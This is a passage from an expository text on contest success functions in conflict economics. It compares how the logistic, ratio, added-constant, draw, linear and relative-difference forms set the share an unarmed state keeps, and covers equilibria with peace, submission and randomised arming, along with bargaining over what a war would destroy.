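A tired victor stops when the next piece of territory would cost more to occupy than it is worth. What A keeps then depends on the cost of occupation and the value of the land, and further spending by B need not reduce it. Hirshleifer's conditions are a reason to expect A to keep some share, but not a reason to expect the logistic curve in particular.

He expected the ratio form to apply under ideal conditions, but those conditions also remove much of the luck from a battle, which makes it more decisive under either form. If k rises from 0.04 to 1, the logistic form gives an unarmed state about one chance in 72 billion of winning against a rival that spends 25. An unarmed state would almost certainly lose an ideal battle under either form.

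## Which other forms leave an abstainer with something?

Besides Hirshleifer's logistic curve, economists have proposed other formulas for contests in which effort only partly determines the outcome. One adds a constant to each side's effort, another allows the contest to end without a winner, and two more use the difference between the efforts, as the logistic form does, but without exponentials. The formulas differ in whether A keeps anything after spending nothing, and even more in how quickly A's share falls as B spends more.

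### A constant added to effort

The simplest change to the ratio form is to credit every party with some effort that it did not make. Amegashie (2006), in *A contest success function with a tractable noise parameter*, proposed a formula that adds the same constant, α, to each side:

p1 = (x1 + α) / (x1 + x2 + 2α)

If A abstains and B spends x2, A's chance of winning is α / (x2 + 2α). If α is 10 billion dollars, A has an 8.3 percent chance when B spends 100 billion and a 1 percent chance when B spends 1,000 billion. If neither side spends anything, the formula gives each a chance of one half, so that case needs no separate convention.

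Amegashie wanted to make it easier to study how far luck, rather than effort, affects behaviour. A larger α gives luck more weight, and the formula always has an equilibrium in which no party has to pick its effort at random. The ratio form does not always have one. Amegashie's formula gives the same chances of winning as a contest in two steps. Chance first determines whether effort will count, with probability (x1 + x2) / (x1 + x2 + 2α). If effort counts, the ratio form with m = 1 picks the winner, and if it does not, a coin toss does. With α = 10 and only B spending, the coin toss happens one time in six when B spends 100 and one time in 51 when B spends 1,000. A can win only by the coin toss, so its chance of winning falls as B spends more.

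The constant can also represent a head start, such as a mountain border or an old stock of weapons. Giebe and Gürtler's innovation contest uses the same formula, with each firm starting with some ideas it did not pay for. A head start is worth much less in a decisive contest. If success follows the ratio form in total strength, x + α, and A has 10 against B's 110, A keeps 23 percent when m is 0.5, 8.3 percent when m is 1, and less than 0.1 percent when m is 3.

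Two states rarely have equal head starts. Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Parametric Contest Success Functions*, allow the constants to differ and treat each party's chance at zero effort as its prior chance of winning. If A's constant is 15 and B's is 5, A has a 75 percent chance before anyone arms, 12.5 percent if B alone spends 100, and 1.5 percent if B alone spends 1,000. They think a single constant mainly suits contests with an organiser, who can announce it in advance. In a war, each side has to estimate the other's head start, such as the defensive value of its mountains.

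Adding a constant breaks scale invariance unless the constants grow in proportion to the efforts, as one of Rai and Sarin's axioms assumes. If B's spending and both constants grow tenfold, A still keeps 12.5 percent. But a constant that represents A's mountains would not grow with B's budget, and Rai and Sarin admit that they cannot offer a genuine justification for this axiom.

The constant also weakens the motive to arm first. With α = 10, B's first billion against an unarmed A raises B's chance only from 50 to 52.4 percent, rather than to 100 percent as under the ratio form. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise* (Boudreau and Shunda, 2015) studies how this affects an understanding between rivals to spend nothing each year, when any breach sends them all back to arming forever. For a prize of 100 each year and α = 10, the paper's formulas give each side 50 a year while the understanding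 holds. A side that breaks it does best by spending 11.6, which leaves it with 56.8 in the first year after subtracting that spending. From then on, both sides spend 15 a year and keep 35. Cheating therefore does not pay if each side values next year's money at 31 percent or more of this year's. Without the constant, a cheat can take almost the whole 100 in the first year, and the threshold rises to 67 percent. Once α reaches a quarter of the prize, neither side arms even without an understanding.

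### Contests that nobody wins

A war may end with neither side in control of the territory. Economists can allow for this by adding a constant, d, to the denominator alone:

p1 = f(x1) / (d + f(x1) + f(x2))

The two sides' chances of winning now add up to less than one. The remainder, d / (d + f(x1) + f(x2)), is the chance of a draw. If f(x) = x, an unarmed A cannot win, but it can still draw. With d = 10, the chance of a draw is 9.1 percent when B spends 100 and 1 percent when B spends 1,000.

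*Contest success function with the possibility of a draw* (Blavatskyy, 2010) derives a formula of this kind from axioms. It sets d = 1, but Jia and colleagues point out that this value is not special, since an analyst can rescale f to match any other value. They suggest thinking of d as the impact of a third party, Nature, whose effort never changes, and of a draw as a win for Nature. The present value of the prize in a patent race has the same formula, with the discount rate in place of d.

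Sometimes an organiser wants draws. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Dasgupta and Nti (1998) in which the organiser keeps the prize if nobody wins it. An organiser who values the prize enough chooses a positive d, while one who cares almost entirely about the contestants' effort sets d to zero, which gives the ratio form with m = 1.

The value of a draw to A depends on who holds the territory afterwards. Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, study rules that award the prize after a tie to A with probability q and to B otherwise. Under Blavatskyy's formula, such a rule works like giving A a head start of q·d and B a head start of (1 − q)·d. If d is 20, q is one half and B spends 100, A's overall chance when it spends nothing is 10/120, or 8.3 percent, the same as with Amegashie's constant of 10.

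If A already holds the land and a draw leaves it there, q is 1. Goel and Goyal note that a boxing champion likewise usually keeps the title after a draw. With d = 10, A then keeps the land 9.1 percent of the time against a rival that spends 100. If a draw ruins the land or gives it to an outsider, A gets nothing, although A may still prefer that to a victory for B.

Other formulas with draws do nothing for an abstainer. One that Jia derived is

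p1 = x1^m / (x1^m + c·x2^m), with c greater than 1

If c is 2 and the two sides spend the same, each wins a third of the time and they draw the other third. But if A spends nothing, B wins for certain, because a draw in this model requires that neither performance exceed the other by enough, and any positive performance is far enough ahead of zero. Goel and Goyal discuss a formula by Vesperoni and Yildizparlak (2019) in which draws also disappear when one side spends nothing. In Blavatskyy's formula, draws are most common when both sides spend little. An unarmed state can therefore hope for a draw if B's army may be too weak to take the land, but not if draws happen only between well-matched armies.

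### A straight line with a cut-off

B can be certain of winning, as it never can under the logistic form, if success rises in a straight line with the difference in effort:

p1 = 1/2 + s(x1 − x2)

The formula applies as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. If the result is below 0, A's chance is 0, and if it is above 1, A's chance is 1. *Difference-form group contests* lists Baik (1998) and Che and Gale (2000) among the first studies of two-player contests that depend on a difference. Che and Gale explored the linear version.

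An unarmed A has a chance of 1/2 − s·x2 until B's spending reaches 1/(2s), and no chance after that. If s is 0.004, each extra billion B spends lowers A's chance by 0.4 percentage points, so A has a 10 percent chance when B spends 100 billion and none when B spends 125 billion. A larger s lowers this cut-off. At s = 0.01, which matches the slope of the logistic form with k = 0.04 when the two sides are equal, A has no chance once B spends 50 billion. Under the logistic form, A would still have an 11.9 percent chance at that level of spending.

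The straight line follows from additive luck if the difference between the two sides' luck is equally likely to take any value within fixed limits. For s = 0.004, the limits are −125 and 125. Luck can't make up for a gap larger than that, so a small effort by a party that is far behind is useless. If B spends 200 billion, A's first 75 billion buys no chance of winning.

Jia and colleagues describe a different route to a linear form, which Skaperdas and Vaidya developed for a court case. A plaintiff and a defendant each pay for a search for evidence. A judge sees the evidence but not what the parties spent, and uses Bayes' rule to revise an initial belief about the defendant's guilt. In one version, each search finds either a piece of evidence of fixed strength or nothing. Spending raises the probability of finding it, which is hP for the plaintiff and hD for the defendant. The parties do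 not know the judge's initial belief and consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

An example shows where the straight line comes from. Suppose that a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four in favour of the side that found it, that the judge convicts when guilt is more likely than innocence, and that a failure to produce evidence counts for nothing. If only the plaintiff finds evidence, the judge convicts whenever the initial belief in guilt was above 0.2, so the plaintiff wins 80 percent of the time. If only the defendant finds evidence, the plaintiff wins 20 percent of the time. If both find it, or neither does, the plaintiff wins half the time. Averaging over these cases gives

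plaintiff's chance = 1/2 + 0.3(hP − hD)

A plaintiff who spends nothing and finds nothing still wins 23 percent of the time against a defendant whose search succeeds nine times in ten. The plaintiff's chance never falls below 20 percent, because hD, the probability that the defendant's search succeeds, cannot exceed 1. This version therefore needs no cut-off. The plaintiff keeps a chance because the defendant can find only one piece of evidence, which is too weak to change the mind of a judge already convinced of guilt.

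In the other version of the model, spending determines how strong the evidence is. The judge multiplies the initial odds by the ratio of the plaintiff's evidence to the defendant's, and the same reasoning gives the plaintiff a chance of FP / (FP + FD), where F is the strength of each side's evidence. This formula belongs to the same general family as the ratio form, and it gives no chance to a plaintiff whose evidence is worthless. So a party that spends nothing may keep something if money buys a better chance of finding evidence, and lose everything if money buys better evidence. Jia and colleagues suggest that the model also applies to voters and consumers. It is harder to apply to a war, since no judge with opinions of their own decides a battle.

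### Relative differences

Beviá and Corchón, in *Relative difference contest success function* (2015), divide the difference between the efforts by the size of the contest. One formula of this type is

p1 = 1/2 + 0.4(x1 − x2) / (x1 + x2)

If A spends nothing, the fraction equals −1 for any positive x2, so A keeps 10 percent whether B spends 100 dollars or 1 trillion. B gets 90 percent of the territory with its first dollar and gains nothing by spending more, as Yu's result implies. The formula is also scale invariant, since doubling both budgets doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction.

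Balart, Chowdhury and Troumpounis (2017), in *Linking individual and collective contests through noise level and sharing rules*, use a special case that is easier to interpret:

p1 = λ·x1 / (x1 + x2) + (1 − λ)/2

With λ = 0.8 this is the formula above. The outcome follows the ratio form with m = 1 with probability 0.8, and is decided by a fair lottery with probability 0.2. Under Amegashie's constant the lottery becomes less likely as budgets grow, but here its probability is fixed. If p is a share, each side keeps a tenth of the territory whatever it invests, and they fight over the remaining 80 percent.

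Balart and colleagues also show that when the two sides spend nearly equal amounts, this formula is just as sensitive to effort as the ratio form with m = λ. The two formulas give similar results even when spending is well away from equal. If A spends 50 against B's 100, the mixture with λ = 0.8 gives A 36.7 percent and the ratio form with m = 0.8 gives it 36.5 percent. If A spends only 1, the mixture gives it 10.8 percent and the ratio form 2.5 percent. If A spends nothing, the mixture gives it 10 percent and the ratio form gives it nothing. An analyst could therefore learn little about which formula was right from contests between well-armed rivals.

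With the fixed share, B's first dollar still cuts A's share from 50 to 10 percent when neither side is armed. Amegashie's constant removes this jump. An abstainer's share also depends on the number of parties. The lottery divides its 20 percent equally, so an abstainer keeps 10 percent against one rival, 6.7 percent against two and 2 percent against nine. This conflicts with the axiom that a contest between two parties should not depend on the others. Amegashie's formula satisfies that axiom but is not scale invariant. Balart and colleagues advise choosing between the formulas according to which property matters more in each case.

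Not every relative difference form leaves an abstainer something. If the coefficient is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the formula becomes the ratio form with m = 1, and an unarmed A gets nothing. At 0.6, A's share is −10 percent. Balart and colleagues interpret negative shares as transfers between the parties or a compulsory fee for taking part. A would then lose a tenth of the prize's value by spending nothing, and would be better off leaving the contest if it could. An analyst who wants a probability has to rule out coefficients above 0.5 or cut the formula off at zero.

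### How fast the share falls

The table shows what happens to an unarmed A when B's spending rises from 100 to 1,000.

| Form | B spends 100 | B spends 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic, k = 0.04 | 1.8% | almost 0 |
| Added constant, α = 10 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Draw, d = 10 | 0 (no winner 9.1%) | 0 (no winner 1.0%) |
| Linear, s = 0.004 | 10% | 0 (cut-off at 125) |
| Relative difference, coefficient 0.4 | 10% | 10% |

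The parameters are illustrative, and they account for most of the differences in the middle column. A would also keep 10 percent against a rival that spends 100 with an added constant of 12.5, or under the logistic form with k at about 0.022. The forms themselves differ in how A's share changes as B spends more. Suppose the parameters in each form are set so that A keeps 10 percent when B spends 100. If B then spends 200, A still keeps 10 percent under the relative difference form, but 5.6 percent with the added constant, 1.2 percent under the logistic form, and nothing under the linear form.

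Predicting what A would keep against a much larger rival therefore requires knowing both how much A keeps now and why. If A has land that no army can reach, its share should hold steady. If it has a fixed number of old weapons, its share should shrink roughly in proportion as B grows. If it relies on luck that has a limited effect, it may lose everything once B reaches a certain size.

### Stopping after a start

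The cases so far assume that A never arms. If A instead arms for years and then stops, it keeps its accumulated stock of arms, which still counts if success depends on stocks rather than on this year's spending.

Suppose A and B each have a stock of 1 when A stops investing, B's stock then triples every year, and success follows the ratio form in stocks with m = 1. If nothing wears out, A's success is 25 percent after one year, when B's stock is 3. It falls to 10 percent after two years, when B's stock is 9, and to 3.6 percent after three, when B's stock is 27. For a state that never invested, it would be zero throughout.

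Weapons rust and become obsolete, however, so A's stock shrinks if A does not replace them. If A loses a fraction δ of its stock each year, B's stock grows by a factor g after replacing its own losses, and A stopped t years ago when the stocks were equal, then

p1 = 1 / (1 + (g / (1 − δ))^(m·t))

With g = 3 and δ = 0.2, B's stock relative to A's grows by a factor of 3.75 a year instead of 3. The next table compares this with the case without depreciation and with two other forms. The logistic column assumes each side's stock was worth $10 billion when A stopped.

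| Years since A stopped | Ratio, no depreciation | Ratio, A loses 20% a year | Logistic, k = 0.04, no depreciation | Relative difference, no depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 21.1% | 31.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 18% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.003% | 12.9% |

In the first three years, most of A's loss comes from B's growth and only a little from depreciation. Over a longer period, depreciation alone can eliminate most of A's share. If B maintains its stock while A's shrinks by 20 percent a year, A's share is still 34 percent after three years but only 9.7 percent after ten.

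Under the logistic form, A's old stock adds little to its chance of winning once B is far ahead. After three years that chance is about 0.003 percent, compared with about 0.002 percent if A had never armed. But under the ratio form, A's chance would be zero without the old stock.

Decisiveness also changes how long A can wait before investing. With no depreciation and m = 3, A falls to 3.6 percent in one year instead of three years. With m = 0.5, it takes two years to fall to 25 percent. If A changes its mind after two years, it has to acquire eight times its existing stock to match what B has, and B's stock will have grown further by the time A finishes.

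A rival that triples its stock every year is an extreme case. If both stocks were worth 100 when A stopped investing and B adds 100 each year, A keeps 20 percent after three years and 8.3 percent after ten. These figures use the ratio form with m = 1 and no depreciation.

In some contests, past spending has no effect. In the simple patent race, a firm's chance of making the discovery this year depends only on what it spends this year, so a firm that stops spending is in the same position as one that never started. A's old stock protects it only if the earlier spending bought something that still works.

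## When does a party choose to invest nothing?

A state that buys no arms saves their whole cost, so it can end up better off than a state that arms and wins more territory. Whether spending nothing is its best choice depends on how much territory its first dollars of arms would win and on how much its rival spends. The residual shares calculated so far are for a fixed level of rival spending. In equilibrium the rival also chooses its spending, and it stops adding arms when winning more territory would cost more than the territory is worth.

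### Peace under the ratio form

Suppose that A and B both value the territory at V and that neither has any arms. By convention each has a one-half chance of winning, so each has a payoff of V/2. If A then spends a small amount e while B still spends nothing, A's chance is

e^m / (e^m + 0) = 1

and its payoff is V − e, which is more than V/2 for any e below V/2. If the territory is worth 100 billion dollars, A can gain almost 50 billion by spending one dollar. A would therefore not stay at zero, so peace is not an equilibrium. The proof works for every positive m, and it does not need an even split. When neither state is armed, at least one of them has a chance below one, and that state can make its victory certain for a dollar.

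One-sided submission is not an equilibrium either. If B spends nothing and A spends 10 billion dollars, A could spend 5 billion and still be sure of getting everything, and it could keep halving its spending forever. A minimum outlay, such as one dollar, would stop A from cutting further, but then B would not stay at zero. When m is 1, B's best response to x1 is √(V·x1) − x1, which is about 316,000 dollars if A spends one dollar. A's best response to that is about 178 million dollars, and after a few more rounds both states spend close to 25 billion.

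Hirshleifer considered it a crucial flaw that the ratio form rules out peace and submission, which do sometimes occur. This objection is only partly convincing. Most states at peace keep an army, so an equilibrium with small positive efforts may describe them better than one with none. Rivals may also hold back because they fear retaliation in later years, as in Boudreau and Shunda's repeated contests, and a model of a single contest omits that motive.

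### Peace under the logistic form

Under the logistic form, A's first dollar against an unarmed rival buys very little. A small increase in A's effort raises its chance at the rate

k·p1·(1 − p1)

The product p1(1 − p1) is largest when p1 is one half, where it equals one quarter. An extra billion therefore adds at most about k/4 to A's chance and k·V/4 billion to its expected territory. If k·V/4 is no more than 1, arming never repays its cost, whatever B spends. Rearranging gives the condition for peace:

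V ≤ 4/k

When V is above 4/k, A's first dollars against an unarmed rival bring in more than they cost, so A arms. Peace is thus an equilibrium exactly when neither state values the prize at more than 4/k. Hirshleifer wrote the condition as an equality, V = 4/k. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proves the inequality version for a wider class of difference-form contests.

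Hirshleifer's example, with k = 0.04 and V = 100, is exactly at the limit. Neither state arms, so each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 50. In the earlier ratio contest for the same prize, with m = 1, each state also had an even chance but spent 25, which reduced its expected payoff to 25.

If each side's performance is its effort plus luck, the standard deviation of that luck is about 1.28/k, so peace requires a prize worth no more than about 3.1 standard deviations. Normally distributed luck with the same spread would raise that limit in Hirshleifer's example from 100 billion to about 114 billion, so peace does not depend on the exact logistic curve.

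Whether an unarmed state always keeps something does not determine whether peace is an equilibrium. Under the relative difference form with a coefficient of 0.4, it always does, but peace is impossible because a state's share jumps when it spends its first dollar. Under the straight-line form with s = 0.004, an unarmed state can lose everything, yet peace is an equilibrium for any prize V up to 1/s, or $250 billion, because spending an extra $1 billion never gains a state more than s·V billion.

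Better weapons can also end a peace. In Ewerhart's model, if a billion dollars buys twice as much fighting power as before, each state behaves as if the prize had doubled in value. With k = 0.04, peace then requires a prize worth no more than 50 billion dollars, down from 100 billion. Ewerhart concludes that advances in weaponry often cause conflict and less often end it. This conclusion depends on luck playing the same role while weapons improve. If battles became twice as unpredictable at the same time, the limit would stay at 100 billion.

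### One side submits

Rivals may value the same prize differently. In Hirshleifer's second example, A values the territory at 400 and B values it at 100, so B is now more likely to invest nothing.

Under the ratio form with m = 1, each state arms until one more billion brings in one more billion's worth of expected territory:

V1·x2 / (x1 + x2)² = 1 and V2·x1 / (x1 + x2)² = 1

Dividing the first condition by the second gives x1/x2 = V1/V2, so A spends four times as much as B and has an 80 percent share. Putting x1 = 4·x2 into either condition gives efforts of 64 for A and 16 for B. A's payoff is 320 − 64 = 256, and B's is 20 − 16 = 4.

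Under the logistic form with k = 0.04, B's valuation is exactly 4/k, so B spends nothing whatever A does. A arms until k·V1·p1·(1 − p1) = 1, which means p1(1 − p1) = 1/16. The solution with A ahead is p1 = 0.933, which requires a lead of 65.8. A's payoff is 373.2 − 65.8 = 307.4. B keeps 6.7 percent of the territory, for a payoff of 6.7.

B's share under the logistic form is only a third of its share under the ratio form, but its payoff is two thirds larger because it spends nothing. Under the ratio form, B spends 16 to hold territory worth 20, and it would lose all of that territory if it spent nothing. Under the logistic form, spending 16 would raise B's share from 6.7 to 12 percent, a gain of territory worth only 5.3. B cannot choose which function applies, so the comparison gives an armed B in a ratio contest no reason to disarm.

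A's restraint matters as much to B as the money B saves. If A valued the territory at 4,000 instead of 400, its effort would rise only from 65.8 to 126.6, because each further billion would add less and less to its chance of winning. B's share would fall to 0.63 percent. When A's valuation is large, B's share is close to 1/(k·V1), so a tenfold increase in the valuation cuts the share to about a tenth. Under the ratio form, the same increase would leave B with a 2.4 percent share, but B's payoff would fall from 4 to 0.06.

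Hirshleifer also explains why the two states never both arm in equilibrium under the logistic form when their valuations differ. An extra billion raises either state's chance by the same amount, k·p1·p2, whoever is ahead. If that gain is just worth a billion to A, it is worth only a quarter of a billion to B, so B cuts back. This argument requires every unit of effort to cost the same. If arms become more expensive as a state buys more of them, both states can arm in equilibrium, with A paying more than B for its last unit.

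### When the weaker state might still fight

B may submit even when its valuation exceeds 4/k. With A's valuation at 400 and k = 0.04, 4/k is 100, but Ewerhart's conditions imply that B submits at any valuation up to about 137. Above that level, B would fight if A spent only 65.8.

Suppose B's valuation is 150. If A is unarmed, B's best response is to spend 32.9. If A arms, B's best response is to stay 32.9 ahead, which keeps its chance of winning at 78.9 percent but means spending more. When A spends 79.4, B would have to spend 112.3 to keep that lead, for an expected payoff of 6.0, and it would get the same payoff by spending nothing. If A spends any more, B's best response drops to zero. Any amount between 0 and 112.3 would be worse for B than either choice when A spends 79.4. For example, if B spent 50, it would win 23.6 percent of the time and lose 14.6 on average.

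Because of this jump, the two states have no equilibrium in fixed efforts. If B were sure to stay unarmed, A would spend 65.8, but B's best response to 65.8 is to spend 98.8. If A spent 85 to keep B out, B would disarm and A would want to cut back to 65.8.

In equilibrium, A always spends 79.4, while B randomises, spending nothing 81 percent of the time and 112.3 the other 19 percent. A's spending makes B indifferent between the two, and B attacks just often enough to stop A from cutting back. Ewerhart calls this pattern insurgency. If A valued the territory at 500, B would attack with the same force but only 9 percent of the time.

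B would be better off if it could promise never to arm. A would then cut its spending to 65.8, and B would keep 6.7 percent of a territory it values at 150, for a payoff of 10 instead of 6. The table compares the two forms, using m = 1 and k = 0.04.

| Valuations of A and B | Form | A's effort | B's effort | B's share | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | Ratio | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
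| 100 and 100 | Logistic | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 400 and 100 | Ratio | 64 | 16 | 20% | 256 | 4 |
| 400 and 100 | Logistic | 65.8 | 0 | 6.7% | 307.4 | 6.7 |
| 400 and 150 | Ratio | 79.3 | 29.8 | 27.3% | 211.6 | 11.2 |
| 400 and 150 | Logistic | 79.4 | 21 on average | 18% | 248.6 | 6.0 |

In the last pair of rows, B does better under the ratio form. The logistic form therefore favours the weaker state in Hirshleifer's two examples, but not in general.

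When the valuations are closer still, both states randomise, which Ewerhart calls war. Ewerhart and Sun (2018), in *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest*, prove that two parties with equal valuations have exactly one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each party chooses among a finite number of efforts, always including zero.

If the value of the territory in Hirshleifer's peaceful example rises from 100 to 110, each state spends nothing 36 percent of the time and 27.7 the rest of the time. If its rival is unarmed, spending 27.7 raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 75.1 percent. If its rival has also spent 27.7, the same spending raises its chance from 24.9 to 50 percent. Either way the increase is worth 27.7, which equals the cost of the arms, so the state is indifferent between arming and not arming. The 36 percent chance that the rival is unarmed makes spending 27.7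 better than spending slightly more or slightly less.

Each state's average payoff in this contest is 37.3, compared with 50 when the territory was worth 100. Making the territory 10 percent more valuable leaves both states about a quarter worse off because it gives them a reason to arm.

In Ewerhart's two-party model, the state with the lower valuation spends nothing at least some of the time in every equilibrium. The result covers normally distributed luck as well as the logistic form. Ewerhart also considers rivals that meet repeatedly, each choosing its best response to how often the other has made each choice in the past. The frequencies of their choices approach the equilibrium over time, so the states don't need to work out the probabilities in advance. That may describe recurring border raids, but a large arms programme happens once and takes years. If A can watch B build 112 billion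 dollars' worth of arms, B is unlikely to surprise A with them.

### Very decisive logistic contests

In the logistic contest, a party may still invest nothing when k is high, even though an unarmed party then keeps very little against an armed rival. Ewerhart and Sun find that, with more than two parties, at most one invests when luck matters a lot. When luck matters little, some parties randomise how much they invest, and others may invest nothing. As k grows, at least two parties sometimes spend nearly as much as the second-highest valuation, and the rest eventually invest nothing.

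*The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) gives an example with three identical parties. When the prize is rescaled to 100, k is 0.0812. In one equilibrium, two parties each spend 62.8 with probability 41.6 percent, 31.3 with probability 20.3 percent and nothing with probability 38.1 percent. The third never spends anything.

About 17 percent of the time, both active parties spend 62.8, and their total spending exceeds the value of the prize. The third party, which spends nothing, gets an average share of 6.4 percent, mostly from the times when the other two also spend nothing. Spending nothing is a best response to what they do, but each of them has an average payoff of 14.3, more than twice the third party's 6.4. Because the parties are identical, the model does not determine which of them will be passive.

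*The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* also considers risk-averse parties whose aversion to a given gamble does not change with their wealth. As with risk-neutral parties, all but possibly one spend nothing at least some of the time. No proof yet covers other kinds of risk aversion.

### Drop-out under the ratio form

Under the ratio form, weak parties can drop out once there are three or more. Suppose a third state, C, considers competing for the territory that A values at 400 and B at 100. If C stays out, A and B spend 64 and 16 when m is 1, or 80 in total. If C spends x3 against them, its chance of winning is

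p3 = x3 / (80 + x3)

C's first dollars therefore each add about V3·80/80², or V3/80, to the expected value of its territory, and later dollars add less. If C values the territory at 80 or less, it does best to invest nothing. A and B then face the same choice as before, so efforts of 64, 16 and 0 are an equilibrium.

When m is 1, a party invests only if it values the prize at more than its rivals spend in total. In a two-party contest, both parties always meet this condition. B faces only A, whose equilibrium effort, V2·p1², is below V2. A third party, C, faces the combined spending of A and B, which can exceed what the prize is worth to C. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) draws the same distinction between two-party contests and larger ones.

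Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*, studied the equilibrium for any number of parties with different valuations or abilities. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a convenient formula for parties that differ only in valuation. If n parties are active, their total effort is

(n − 1) / (1/V1 + 1/V2 + ... + 1/Vn)

For A and B, this is 1 / (1/400 + 1/100) = 80. At least two parties are always active, so peace and one-sided submission remain impossible with any number of parties.

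If C values the territory at 90, it enters, but it spends only 5 and has a payoff of 0.3. If C values it at 150, A and C together spend 109, which is more than the territory is worth to B, so B drops out instead. Whether a party invests can thus depend on how strong its competitors are, even if its own valuation and abilities stay the same. In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) use unequal valuations to explain why few groups lobby for a political favour and why they spend little compared with its value.

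C spends nothing for a different reason than an abstainer does under the logistic form. When C values the territory at 80, it stays out of the ratio contest because entering would cost more than it would gain, and it keeps nothing. Under the logistic form with k = 0.04, A would spend 83.2 against the same two rivals, B and C, which would each keep 3.3 percent without arming.

Whether parties drop out of a ratio contest also depends on m. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) finds that a party with an exponent below 1 always invests something in equilibrium. Its share rises so steeply from zero investment that a small enough investment always gains it more than it spends. With m = 0.5, a state that valued the territory at only 10 would still spend about 0.2 against A and B and get a 4.3 percent share.

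When m is above 1, some parties may arm while others do not, even if all are equal. Ewerhart (2025) studies such equilibria in *On asymmetric equilibria in rent-seeking contests with strictly increasing returns*. For example, suppose three states all value the territory at 100 and m is 1.4. In one equilibrium, each spends 31.1 and has a payoff of 2.2. In another, two states spend 35 each and have payoffs of 15, while the third spends nothing and gets nothing. The third state would lose money on average if it spent anything, because a small force achieves little and a large one costs too much. It would lose about 0.7 by spending 1, and about 1.2 by spending 26.

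Even with only two parties, one may invest nothing if m is high enough. With valuations of 400 for A and 100 for B, there is no equilibrium in fixed efforts once m exceeds about 1.19, because B would lose by arming. B cannot always stay out either, since A would then cut its effort almost to nothing and B would want to arm again. The solution resembles that for the insurgency in the logistic contest, and Ewerhart (2021) notes that two studies from 2017 worked it out for the ratio form. At m = 1.5, A always spends 52.9, while B spends nothing 60 percent of the time and 33.3 the other 40 percent, with an expected payoff of zero in both cases.

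## What can an unarmed party get by bargaining?

So far, each state's success in the contest has determined what it gets. But rival states usually negotiate before they fight, and many never fight at all. Arms still matter in the negotiations, because neither state will accept less than it expects from a war. A state that would lose everything in a war may still get something if its rival would rather not fight.

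### Choosing between arms and output

Economists often study such bargaining with a model in which two states each divide their resources between arms and production. The states then either fight over everything they have produced or agree on how to share it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace the model to work by Haavelmo in 1954, which economists largely ignored until Hirshleifer and others took up the subject decades later.

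The prize in this model is the states' combined output, which shrinks whenever either of them arms because, as Hausken (2005) points out in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, arming takes resources away from production. Suppose that two equally productive states could make 60 and 40 units of output if neither armed. Under the ratio form with m = 1, each puts 25 units' worth of resources into arms, leaving 50 units of output, of which each gets 25 on average. The poorer state does as well as the richer one, a result Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. This happens because a unit of arms reduces the combined output by one unit whichever state buys it, so both have the same reason to arm.

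A newcomer also does less harm when it brings output of its own. If a third state that could make 50 units joins these two, each state's payoff falls from 25 to 16.7, compared with 11.1 if three states fight over a fixed prize of 100.

Differences in productivity affect who wins. Suppose A has 15 million workers and B has 40 million, and a million workers produce 4 units in A but only 1 unit in B. Without armies, A would make 60 units and B would make 40. A million soldiers fight equally well for either state, but A gives up four times as much output to field them. Under the ratio form with m = 1, A puts 8.3 million people in its army and B puts in 16.7 million. Total output falls from 100 units to 50, and A, the more productive state, gets only a third of it. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992) likewise finds that power is inversely related to the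 productive value of a party's resources, and that two parties can cooperate even while one dominates the other.

Under the logistic form with k = 0.04 and armies measured in millions, A does best with no army. B's best response is an army of 19.8 million, which leaves 80.2 units of output. A keeps 31 percent of this, or 25 units. If A moved a million workers into an army, it would gain about 0.7 units from its larger share but lose about 1.2 units as its part of the drop in output. A's 25 units are more than the 16.7 it would get under the ratio form, but far less than the 60 it could produce if nobody could take them.

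### Dividing what a war would destroy

Garfinkel and Skaperdas let the states negotiate after they have chosen their arms. If the talks fail, they go to war and the winner takes everything that survives. Suppose that A is unarmed and certain to lose, that 100 units are at stake, and that a war would destroy 20 of them. War would give B 80 units and A nothing, so both states do at least as well under any peaceful division that gives B at least 80.

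If they split the saved 20 equally, B gets 90 and A gets 10. Now suppose A has a 6.7 percent chance of winning, the unarmed state's chance under the logistic form in Hirshleifer's second example. War would give A 5.4 on average and B 74.6, so A gets 15.4 after an equal split of the saving.

The saving need not be split equally. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a bargaining game in which one state makes a final offer, and the other can do no better than accept an offer worth what it would have got from fighting. The state making the offer keeps everything that the war would have destroyed. The table shows what A gets under different rules.

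| How the states settle | A has no chance of winning | A has a 6.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| B makes a final offer | 0 | 5.4 |
| Shares equal the chances of winning | 0 | 6.7 |
| Equal split of the saving | 10 | 15.4 |
| A makes a final offer | 20 | 25.4 |

Even if the contest success function gives A no chance of winning, A can therefore get anything from 0 to 20 percent of the prize, depending on the negotiations. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that standard theories of bargaining predict an equal split, which would give A 10 percent, when the two sides are in symmetrical positions, for example when each can keep making counteroffers. An unarmed state facing an army on its border may not be in such a position, so 10 percent is probably optimistic for many real cases.

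If φ is the fraction of the prize that survives a war and p is A's chance of winning, an equal split gives

A's share = φ·p + (1 − φ)/2

When φ is 0.8 and p follows the ratio form with m = 1, this is the relative difference form from earlier, in which an abstainer keeps 10 percent however much its rival spends. Bargaining is therefore one reason an abstainer's share might not shrink as its rival grows, but only if a stronger B would still do as much damage by fighting. If B's larger army could win with only 5 units of damage, A's share would fall to 2.5 percent.

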